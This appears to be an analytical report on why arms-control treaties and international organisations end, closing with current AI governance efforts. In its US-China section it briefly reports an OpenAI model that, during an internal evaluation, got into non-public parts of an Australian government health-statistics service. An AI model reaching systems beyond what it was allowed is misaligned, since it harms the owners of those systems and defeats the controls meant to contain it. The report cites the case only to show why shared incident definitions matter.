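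Even so, Bush would probably have left. In the same year, he rejected the Kyoto Protocol and the draft inspection treaty for biological weapons. Congress had already made national missile defence official policy. Some conservative lawyers argued that the ABM Treaty had ended with the Soviet Union, which would have given the government grounds to stop complying without notice. Helfer finds that states that are determined enough leave organisations even when there is no exit clause, as Indonesia did when it left the United Nations in 1965 before returning the next year.

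Without the withdrawal clause, leaving would have been harder. Putin could not have acknowledged an American right to leave, and members of Congress would have had a better argument that the president was breaking the law. That might have delayed the exit or persuaded Bush to offer Russia something in return, but it probably would not have kept the treaty in force for another twenty years.

The withdrawal clause had been available since 1972, but no president used it when the five-year deadline passed, when the Krasnoyarsk radar appeared or when Reagan wanted defences in space. For most of that time, Congress was unwilling to pay for a national missile defence, or the technology was not ready. By 2001 both obstacles were much smaller, and the Bush administration wanted to build the system.

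It is also uncertain whether the United States would have refused to sign without the clause. The officials who insisted on it had influence in the negotiations, but Nixon wanted an agreement and might have overruled them, and the Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2. Article XV probably made the exit quicker and less hostile, but this case gives little support to the stronger claims on either side.

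### North Korea and the landmine ban

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids most of its parties from acquiring nuclear weapons, has a similar withdrawal clause, with three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, after international inspectors demanded access to two suspicious sites. It suspended its withdrawal that June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the next day, because it had only one day of notice left.

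The Vienna Convention allows a state to revoke a notice before it takes effect but has no rule for pausing one. If North Korea had revoked its first notice, it had to give another three months' notice. The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty have never settled whether North Korea is still a member, and Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, the Security Council demanded that it retract its announcement of withdrawal, but it did not comply. The legal dispute has made North Korea's position less respectable, but the case shows that a notice period can do little when a state is already close to a bomb and willing to accept isolation.

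The recent departures from the 1997 landmine ban were more orderly. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined the ban and has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine since its full-scale invasion. Their governments argued that they might need mines to slow a Russian attack. They had accepted the ban when an invasion seemed much less likely, so their use of the exit clause looks like the insurance that Helfer describes. The departures also weakened the ban, which depends partly on the belief that no decent government uses these weapons. Norway, which also borders Russia, decided to stay.

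Ukraine couldn't leave in the same way, because withdrawal from the landmine treaty does not take effect while the departing state is at war. The rule is meant to keep the ban in place when governments are most tempted to use mines. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, although the treaty does not provide for suspension, and several other parties objected.

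## Several causes at once: the end of the INF and New START treaties

The United States left the ABM Treaty mainly because it wanted to build a missile defence that the treaty banned. Two later treaties with Russia ended for reasons that are harder to separate. The INF Treaty, which banned a class of missiles, ended in 2019 after Russia violated it, China greatly expanded its missile forces and the United States withdrew. New START, which capped long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation.

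One way to test whether something caused an event is to ask whether the event would have happened without it. The answer has to come from indirect evidence, such as how a government behaved before the supposed cause appeared or how it acted in a similar case.

The test can mislead when several causes are at work. Suppose a violation alone gives a 60 percent chance that the other party leaves, and a third country's build-up alone gives a 50 percent chance, independently. Together they give a chance of 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 80 percent. Removing only the violation lowers the chance by 30 points, and removing only the build-up lowers it by 20. These effects add up to 50 points, but removing both causes lowers the chance by 80. If an exit required both causes, removing either would prevent it, so each would seem fully responsible. Dividing responsibility for a treaty's end into percentages therefore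 makes little sense.

### The missile ban and the 9M729

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. Missiles of the same range remained legal on ships and aircraft. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, counted 851 visits by American inspectors and 540 by Russian inspectors. The ban had no end date, but the inspection period expired at midnight on 31 May 2001, according to the Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed*.

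After that, each side had to rely on its own monitoring. American intelligence agencies believe that Russia began secretly developing a new cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s. Russia first tested it from a fixed launcher at ranges well over 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher at ranges under 500 kilometres. Each kind of test could look legal by itself, but together they let Russia develop a mobile, ground-launched missile with a banned range.

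American analysts noticed the tests in 2008 but took years to establish that the missile was ground-launched. The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and accused it publicly in July 2014. Continued inspections might not have helped much, because they covered only listed sites, and an inspector can't tell a cruise missile's range by looking at it.

Other governments had to judge the accusation without seeing most of the evidence. Russia denied that the missile existed until the United States published its designation, 9M729, in late 2017. Russia then said that the missile's maximum range was less than 480 kilometres. In October 2018 NATO's secretary general said only that the "most plausible assessment" was that Russia was in violation, but by December the allies had concluded that it was. Later events support that conclusion. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister said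 that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine, and one reportedly flew more than 1,200 kilometres.

Russia made three counter-charges, two of which were weak. It said that the target missiles in American missile defence tests were banned missiles, but the treaty allowed old rocket stages to be used for research. It also said that armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile, but a drone returns to base after an attack.

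The third charge was more serious. The United States had installed MK-41 launchers in Romania for missile defence, and its warships use similar launchers to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. American officials replied that the land version lacked the software and equipment for Tomahawks. The Congressional Research Service thought this complied with the treaty but that Russia would be hard to convince. In August 2019, 16 days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a Tomahawk from an MK-41 launcher on land. The Pentagon said that the launchers in Europe were configured differently, but the Russian worry had some technical basis.

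President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the INF Treaty, citing Russia's violation of the treaty and China's absence from it. In December his administration gave Russia 60 days to comply. Russia offered to display the missile, but the administration insisted that Russia destroy it. The United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019, Russia suspended its own participation the same day, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

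### Would the INF Treaty have lasted?

Without Russia's violation, the INF Treaty would probably have survived beyond 2019. The Obama administration wanted to keep it, and at first the Trump administration did too. In December 2017, Trump's officials announced sanctions and research on a new missile, and promised to drop both if Russia complied. NATO's European members accepted the American exit because of the 9M729, the Russian missile that broke the treaty, and would have been much harder to persuade without it.

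However, the United States had stayed in the treaty for four years after accusing Russia of violating it, and in early 2017 Defense Secretary James Mattis said that the violation gave Russia no significant military advantage, so the violation doesn't explain the timing well. A change of personnel may help explain it. John Bolton, who had argued in 2011 for leaving the treaty or extending it to other countries, became national security adviser six months before Trump's announcement.

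Russia also had reasons to want such missiles whether or not it could hide them. In 2007 its defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, told his American counterpart that Russia wanted to leave the treaty to counter Iran, Pakistan and China. According to the Deep Cuts Commission's *INF Treaty Compliance*, Russian critics thought the ban burdened their country more because its neighbours had such missiles. Some officers still resented that Gorbachev had agreed to scrap the Oka, a missile with a range below the treaty's minimum. In *No Losers*, Perkovich argues that cheating may reveal a change in the military balance that both parties ought to address. If he is right about Russia, it might have withdrawn openly had it been unable to cheat.

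China's role in the end of the INF treaty is less certain. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *PACOM boss says INF treaty is outdated* reported that in 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, said 90 percent of China's missiles were of the kind the treaty banned, while the United States had none. In the Heritage Foundation's *The INF Treaty*, a supporter of leaving called Russia's violation only half of the story. But The National Interest's *China's Missiles Are a Dumb Reason for America to Quit the INF* reports that the analyst Gregory Kulacki pointed out that the American nuclear arsenal was more than ten times the size of China's. The treaty also allowed the United States to put missiles on ships and aircraft in the Pacific.

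In its December 2018 ultimatum to Russia, the United States demanded nothing of China. If the ultimatum was sincere, Chinese missiles alone were not enough to make the United States leave the INF Treaty. But it may have been a gesture to worried allies, since few expected Russia to destroy a missile it had spent a decade developing. China had probably influenced both parties, because its missiles were also one of Russia's stated reasons for wanting to leave. Without China's build-up, Russia might never have developed the 9M729, so the two causes can't be treated as independent, unlike the causes in the invented example above.

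The withdrawal clause almost certainly made the least difference. Unlike in the ABM case, the United States could claim a material breach, and it did so when it suspended its obligations. Congress had already declared that it had the legal right to suspend the treaty. Without the clause, Washington and Moscow would have argued more about the law, but the treaty would still have stopped restraining them.

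The Russian violation is therefore the most likely cause of the US withdrawal in 2019, though the treaty might have ended later anyway because Russia wanted the missiles.

After the INF treaty ended, Russia promised not to deploy the missiles it had banned unless the United States did. In August 2025 the Russian foreign ministry announced that Russia no longer considered itself bound by this moratorium, citing American missile deployments in Asia and plans for Europe. The United States had sent a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines in 2024. But American officials had never believed in the moratorium, because by their account Russia had been deploying one of the banned missiles, the 9M729, since late 2016. In November 2024 Russia had fired another missile in the formerly banned class, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro.

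### New START loses its inspections

New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. It counted each bomber as one warhead. The two countries exchanged data twice a year, and each could inspect the other up to 18 times a year.

The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to resume them, complaining that Western sanctions and travel restrictions made it harder for Russian inspectors to work in the United States. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, although Russia said it would stay within the treaty's limits.

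Moscow then stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces (Isachenkov 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*), though it soon clarified that it would still give notice of missile launches under an older agreement. The United States withheld its own data in response. That June the Biden administration offered unconditional talks on what should replace the treaty (Madhani 2023, *White House wants to engage Russia on nuclear arms control post-treaty*). Russia declined to negotiate while the United States was arming Ukraine.

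The limits seem to have held fairly well without inspections. In January 2025 the State Department judged that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and might have exceeded it by a small number at times. But the department could no longer confirm that Russia was complying.

### An end date is different from an exit

New START would have expired on 5 February 2026 even if Russia had never suspended it. The treaty had a ten-year term and allowed an extension of up to five years. Biden and Putin agreed on the full five years in February 2021, two weeks after Biden took office and two days before the treaty would have lapsed. The Trump administration had been holding out for broader terms, so the treaty might have lapsed if its original ten years had ended a month earlier, while Trump was still president.

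The INF Treaty would have continued if neither government had done anything, whereas New START would end unless both acted. Suppose each government independently has a 10 percent chance of firmly opposing a treaty, a 40 percent chance of not caring much and a 50 percent chance of wanting to keep it. A treaty without an end date survives unless at least one government is firmly opposed, so its chance of survival is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent. A treaty that needs renewal survives only if both want to keep it, so its chance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 percent. An end date also lets a reluctant government leave without giving notice or naming the extraordinary events that justify withdrawal. But it can make a cautious state more willing to sign, as an exit clause can.

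New START's known end date does not seem to have caused Russia's suspension. In theory, players who know which round is the last have less reason to cooperate, but Russia stopped inspections more than three years before the treaty was due to end, during the war in Ukraine. In September 2025 Putin also proposed that both countries keep to the limits for a year after the treaty expired. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the United States never formally accepted.

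Under the but-for test, the end date explains why the treaty stopped binding the parties but not why they failed to replace it. The war had badly damaged relations, and the United States wanted a deal that included China. China has consistently refused such talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller.

### What the two sides have done since

Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months while they discussed a new agreement. When the six months were up, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. In Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026), a Russian envoy said the treaty expired because the United States wanted to use what he called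 its breakaway nuclear capability, probably meaning stored warheads that it could put back on missiles. Sputnik is Russian state media, and the envoy had an interest in blaming Washington.

American policy has also moved towards a wider role for nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association covered this shift in *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (August 2026) and *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (September 2026). New START did not limit tactical weapons, so its expiry did not make the push for them possible.

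Both governments still talk about a new agreement. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have started "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). In November the American ambassador to NATO suggested that a treaty among all the nuclear powers was possible, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti (2026). Three days later Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). Neither Russia nor the United States has to report how many weapons it has any more, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether they still observe the old limits.

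### Must arms control fail?

The strategist Colin Gray argued in his 1992 book *House of Cards* that arms control must fail between hostile states, because rivals won't accept or keep limits when relations are bad enough for the limits to matter. Once relations improve, limits are easy to agree on but no longer needed.

In *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, Dodge (2026) takes up this view, arguing that the United States follows treaties to the letter while its adversaries use them to hold back American programmes and ignore the ones they find inconvenient. The Soviet Union increased its warheads after signing the ABM Treaty, and Russia agreed to cuts as the United States was leaving it. Dodge takes this as evidence against the idea that American restraint produces restraint in others. But both changes might have happened regardless of the ABM Treaty, because the 1972 agreement on offensive weapons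 left plenty of room for growth and Russia after the Soviet collapse was too poor to maintain its old arsenal.

Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, reply that states have reached agreements in bad times as well as good, and that violations need not end them. The ABM Treaty survived a Soviet violation, the radar at Krasnoyarsk. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the INF Treaty while earlier Soviet violations remained unresolved. A treaty that one side is breaking may still be worth keeping if it provides information that would otherwise be hard to get or share with allies.

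Their other main example, the SALT II treaty of 1979, is weaker. It never entered into force, although both sides said they would observe it. In 1986 Reagan abandoned its limits, partly because of Soviet violations. Cheating helped end both SALT II and the INF Treaty, but in each case the United States waited years before acting and had other reasons to want the limits gone.

Gray's claim is also hard to test, because his followers can attribute any success to better relations. Egel and Vaynman describe the INF Treaty as a product of tense times, but a sceptic could say that Gorbachev had already begun to ease tensions. Even so, the treaty required two armed rivals to destroy almost 2,700 missiles, many of them new, and the ban held for about twenty years. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that arms control fails whenever it matters. The sceptics have a stronger case when they say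 that a treaty can't stop a government that has decided it needs the banned weapon, as Russia apparently had by the time it tested the 9M729.

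## What large samples show about why agreements end

The Kyoto Protocol and the INF Treaty are well known partly because they went badly, and treaties that nobody left get less attention. Famous failures can show how an agreement breaks down, but they are a biased sample, so they can't show how often agreements break down or which causes are most common. Several researchers have tried to find out by counting exits from treaties, international organisations and military alliances.

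### How often states leave

Helfer counted 1,547 exits from multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications, a ratio of about 1 to 21. Only 191 (3.5 percent) of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945 had ever had a member exit. Exits became more frequent over the decades, but so did ratifications, and the exit rate stayed roughly level or fell slightly.

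Older treaties were more likely to have lost a member. Of those concluded between 1945 and 1949, 14 percent had lost at least one by 2004. Helfer suggests that treaties may have a shelf life. A simpler explanation is that members had more time to leave the older treaties, with more than fifty years for a treaty from 1947 but only four for one from 2000.

These figures include exits that were merely administrative. Governments sometimes leave old labour conventions that no longer serve a purpose, and joining a new version of a treaty can automatically end membership of the old one. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* used UN records for 1945–2010 and found that only 572 of 1,430 withdrawals involved one state leaving while others remained bound.

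Helfer also left out threats to leave, withdrawal notices that were revoked before taking effect, and treaties with only two parties. The last omission matters most for arms control, because it excludes the ABM Treaty and other nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow.

### Who leaves

*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) reports 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022 from international organisations, defined as treaty-based bodies with at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. The count comes mainly from news reports, so it may miss some obscure cases. It averages three or four withdrawals a year, and the rate has not risen recently. The withdrawals involved 127 countries but only 90 organisations, about one in six, according to Good Authority's *Good to know exiting an international organization*.

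Countries that leave often want different policies from the other members and are often losing power relative to them. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas explain this as bargaining, in which a declining state forces a decision before it loses more influence. The models of shifting power predict something similar, which also fits one reading of Japan's exit from the Washington Naval Treaty.

Nationalist and populist governments were not systematically more likely to leave, and neither were members of organisations with tough enforcement. States carry out only about a tenth of their threats to leave, and about half of those that leave come back.

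The brief also says that one country's exit does not usually set off others. This is not fully settled, because Schmidt cites an earlier study by the same two scholars as evidence that one exit makes others more likely.

### What an exit does to the members who stay

*When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) covers 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014, of which 136 died. An organisation counted as dead if it fell below three members, held no full meeting for ten years or closed its secretariat, but not if it merged or was replaced.

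They used a Cox model, which estimates how much an event multiplies an organisation's risk of dying at a given age:

risk = baseline risk at that age × e^(βx).

For a yes-or-no event, x is 1 if the event happened in the previous year and 0 if it didn't. If β is 0, the event makes no difference. The model also accounts for each organisation's size, region and purpose, and the two world wars. The multipliers and 95 percent ranges in the table below follow from the published estimates and standard errors.

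| Event in the previous year | β (standard error) | Risk of death multiplied by | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any member announces its exit | 0.455 (0.711) | 1.6 | 0.4–6.4 |
| Each additional member that does so | 0.264 (0.341) | 1.3 | 0.7–2.5 |
| A founding member does so | 1.664 (0.669) | 5.3 | 1.4–19.6 |
| An economically powerful member does so | −36.989 (0.288) | almost 0 | not meaningful |

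Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas conclude that exits do not generally end organisations, even when several members leave, but that a founder's exit can. The evidence for the first claim is weak, because the data are consistent with a single exit doing anything from cutting the risk of an organisation ending by 60 percent to raising it sixfold.

There is only thin evidence that an organisation benefits when a great power leaves. A model produces a number like the −37 for powerful members when no organisation died in the year after one of them left. But there were only about 100 of these exits, and the average organisation had a 0.7 percent chance of dying in any year. If the exits had made no difference, there would still have been about a 50 percent chance of seeing no deaths (0.993¹⁰⁰). The study does report mostly similar results over longer periods, and there are plausible examples, such as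 UNESCO, which reformed before the United States returned in 2003. The estimate for founders is statistically stronger, but it comes from 74 exits and probably only two or three deaths.

An earlier draft, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, covered 1815–2014 and reached a different conclusion about mass departures. It found that an organisation was about three times as likely to die when a third of its members left as when few or none did. (It also found that organisations tended to survive the exit of a regional hegemon, the dominant state in its region, but there were only 39 organisation-years with such an exit.)

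One reason for the difference may be that the published study dropped two small organisations. One was CENTO, a Cold War alliance that ended in 1979 when Turkey, Pakistan and Iran left. An organisation with fewer than three members counts as dead by definition, so the exits and the death were the same event. That is a good reason to leave CENTO out of the statistics, but an AI agreement among three or four leading countries could end the same way.

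Members had withdrawn from only 7 percent of the organisations that ended, even counting withdrawals many years earlier. An organisation can also count as surviving after it has failed at its purpose. The League of Nations was founded to prevent another world war, but by this measure it lasted until April 1946, after the Second World War had ended.

### The price of leaving

Schmidt asked whether leaving a treaty makes other states less willing to cooperate with the state that left. He examined 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a treaty unilaterally, and counted how many of the departing state's existing treaties other states ratified each year.

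Like some of the Kyoto studies, the paper compared changes in two groups: the departing state's former treaty partners and similar states that were never in the treaty. In its illustrative example, the partners' average falls by 1 after the exit, from 1.5 ratifications to 0.5, and the outsiders' average falls by 0.5, from 1 to 0.5. The estimated effect of the exit is the difference, −0.5.

In the seven years after a state left a treaty, its former partners ratified 7.9 percent fewer such treaties than comparable outsiders. An average treaty has about 25 members, who would otherwise have made around 368 of these ratifications in that time. The exit leads to about 29 fewer, or slightly more than one per partner. The effect was larger when a major power left. When a state left a security or economic treaty, cooperation on other subjects also declined.

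Outsiders also knew about the exit but did not change their behaviour. Schmidt concludes that leaving damages a state's relations with particular partners, rather than simply giving it a worldwide reputation for unreliability. Ratifications generally did not fall before the exit, which is some evidence that the exit was not just a symptom of relations that had already worsened.

The value of the missing ratifications is harder to judge. The study counts minor and major treaties equally, and joining a treaty with a hundred parties does little for any one of them. Only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties, so Schmidt added a case study of France, which in 1966 left a NATO agreement on allied forces. Its allies were angry, but their ratifications of treaties with France had recovered by 1972. A penalty this small is unlikely to keep a government in a treaty that it thinks endangers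 its security.

### Why alliances end early

Military alliances resemble arms limits in that a broken promise can endanger a partner. Leeds and Savun (2006), in *Premature Alliance Termination*, studied 304 two-party alliances signed between 1816 and 1989. Of these, 34 percent ended in violation, and the members replaced another 25 percent with a new agreement. A further 16 percent ended after serving their purpose, and 11 percent ended because an outside power conquered a member.

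The violation rate of one in three and Helfer's 3.5 percent measure different things. Most of these alliances had already ended, whereas many of Helfer's treaties were still in force and could lose members later.

Leeds and Savun estimated the risk of violation separately from the risk of renegotiation, because the two may have different causes. They also compared each alliance's circumstances with those at the time of signing, while earlier studies had looked only at changes over the previous few years. An alliance was more likely to end early if a member had become much stronger or weaker, if its political system had changed, if the outside threat had shrunk or if it had found a new ally. A weaker partner is less useful, while a stronger state may no longer need help. Unlike the research on organisations, this study does not single out declining states.

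Democracies were less likely to violate their alliances. In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, Leeds and two colleagues later studied alliances from 1919 to 2001. When the groups that supported a government changed, non-democracies became more likely to abandon an alliance early, but democracies did not. The American exits from the Paris Agreement fit this finding poorly, since each followed a change of party in the White House. But leaving the agreement was lawful and much less dangerous than deserting an ally. Democracies may also keep their promises partly because they promise less. When they ally with each other, they more often agree only to consult in a crisis.

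### Are treaties born of consensus weaker?

Nzelibe (2018), in *The Breakdown of International Treaties*, argues that a treaty won through a hard political fight is likely to outlast one with overwhelming support. The fight drives off half-hearted supporters, and the groups that win it are organised and ready to defend the treaty later.

Nzelibe mainly compares trade and investment treaties. Trade agreements often pass legislatures by narrow margins after exporters have fought industries that want protection, and the WTO has endured. Investment treaties, which protect foreign investors' property, often pass with little opposition because nobody knows who will bear the cost. The cost becomes clear when arbitrators rule against a government, and by then few groups care enough to defend the treaty. Several governments have withdrawn after such rulings. Nzelibe sees the same weakness in the treaty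 that created the International Criminal Court, which some African governments turned against.

The argument is plausible, but it relies on a few chosen comparisons rather than a count. As Nzelibe acknowledges, a country that leaves a trade treaty can also expect its partners to raise tariffs. That risk, rather than any domestic fight, could explain why trade treaties last. The WTO also looks less resilient than it did in 2018, because the United States disabled its appeals body in 2019 while remaining a member.

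Comparing only treaties in force also introduces selection bias, because it leaves out the many contested treaties that were defeated before they took effect. Provoking opposition to a particular treaty might prevent it from ever taking effect.

The older arms treaties give the idea mixed support at best. The ABM Treaty met almost no opposition in the US Senate, yet lasted thirty years. In Japan, the dispute over the 1930 naval limits strengthened the treaty's opponents. Nzelibe also limits his argument to binding treaties that courts can enforce, which excludes most arms control.

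### What the counts cannot see

A low exit rate has the same weakness that Downs and colleagues saw in a high compliance rate, because states often sign treaties that require only what they already intended to do. Suppose 900 of 1,000 treaties require little, and 1 percent of them ever lose a member, while the other 100 require a lot, and 25 percent of them lose a member. The overall rate is then 3.4 percent, close to Helfer's figure, even though a quarter of the demanding treaties have lost a member.

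Schmidt notes that the UN records do not show when a state stops complying without formally leaving, so they miss secret violations. The Soviet Union secretly violated the Biological Weapons Convention but would appear in such data as a compliant member. If the data covered two-party treaties, the INF Treaty would appear as an American exit, without any record of the Russian missile that did most to cause it. Cheating may even lower the exit rate, since a state that can break a treaty secretly has less reason to leave.

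Organisations are also a poor proxy for arms limits. Many provide services, such as technical standards or loans, that the remaining members can still use after one leaves. Each state benefits from an arms limit mainly through its rivals' restraint, and one departure may make that worthless. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out that the organisation data exclude the INF Treaty and the Paris Agreement because neither counts as a formal organisation.

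Of the failure modes, shifts in power and political change inside a member state have the most support from these studies. But the studies don't test whether a commitment problem explains why states leave when their power changes. A state may also leave simply because the agreement has become less useful to it. Lawful exit seems uncommon, and organisations often survive it, but the samples contain too few arms treaties to show whether those treaties would too.

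Free riding is much harder to see in a count of exits, because the count leaves out states that never joined. It would record the Kyoto Protocol's loss of major emitters as a single withdrawal, by Canada.

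## What has been agreed on AI, and who has reason to stay out

Governments and companies have agreed on very little about advanced AI, so there are few exits to count. As of early December 2026, no agreement between governments limits how capable an AI system may be or how much computing power anyone may use to train one. The United States and China have agreed to talk, and AI companies have made voluntary promises, but anything stronger is still a proposal.

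### Washington and Beijing

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI seventh among the visit's results. The White House announced the same two measures but called the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. The first AI talks had taken place shortly before the visit, as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

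Hours before the White House published its list, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. That is still a fair description, because the list leaves basic terms unsettled. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the White House did not define an "incident", and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

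The definition matters for cases like the one in June 2026, when an OpenAI model in an internal training and evaluation exercise got into non-public parts of an Australian government service that publishes health statistics. From what has been made public so far, an official could not tell whether to report such an incident to Beijing. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites a warning by Christopher LaRoche in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

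Each government has some reason to free ride even on this modest arrangement. It gains from the other's warnings, but its own warnings reveal its companies' failures, so it may prefer to receive warnings without sending any. With only two parties, though, either can stop sending warnings if the other does, and repeated dealings can sustain this kind of exchange.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither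 side has explained how it will work. "Involved" could describe a general who approves a list of targets drawn up by software, or one who only switches the system on. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi in broader and vaguer terms than Bessent's, saying that AI must always remain under human control.

The governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. In October, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before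 release, but Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

### What companies have promised

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu. A few more joined later. Each of the sixteen promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, stating what levels of risk it considered intolerable and how it would stay below them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those levels.

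METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the deadline. Companies face no penalty for breaking the commitments, and each sets its own thresholds. The commitments work much like the Paris Agreement's climate pledges, except that no treaty obliges anyone to report.

The promise to pause training has been the hardest to keep. Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 the company replaced this with a policy that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

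OpenAI wrote a similar concern into the April 2025 version of its safety framework. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it won't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind also warned in its 2025 framework that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other developers adopted them. (In August 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI was going to rewrite its safety rules, so the wording of its clause may change.)

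There is a reasonable case for such clauses. A company that keeps an expensive safeguard after its rivals have dropped theirs loses customers, and the public may be hardly any safer. The option to relax a safeguard, like an exit clause, may also make a company willing to promise more. It gives rivals slightly less reason to cut corners, since they lose their advantage once OpenAI does the same.

But the public, not the rival, bears most of the added risk, and the developer that triggers the clause may never have promised anything. Suppose each of ten developers independently has a 10 percent chance of releasing a dangerous model without safeguards. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, and that single release could give all the others a reason to relax their own safeguards.

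### Two proposals for real limits

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a lab could pass one only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested measuring AI ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

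If a model gave the N words that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂, … , p_N, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight words. Better models have lower perplexity, so the limit would be a minimum.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought that limiting perplexity would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. Similarly, when the Washington Naval Treaty capped battleships, navies turned to cruisers. Kaplan's objections are to perplexity as the measure,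 so a lab could accept them and still want limits.

The most detailed proposal for governments is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute, an American nonprofit, has long warned that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could cause human extinction. The proposed treaty would postpone superintelligence until somebody knows how to build it safely, possibly for decades.

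Its central term is a compute cap, counted in FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations that a computer performs during training.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

The treaty's ceiling is low enough that it would have banned the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty would still let people use existing models.

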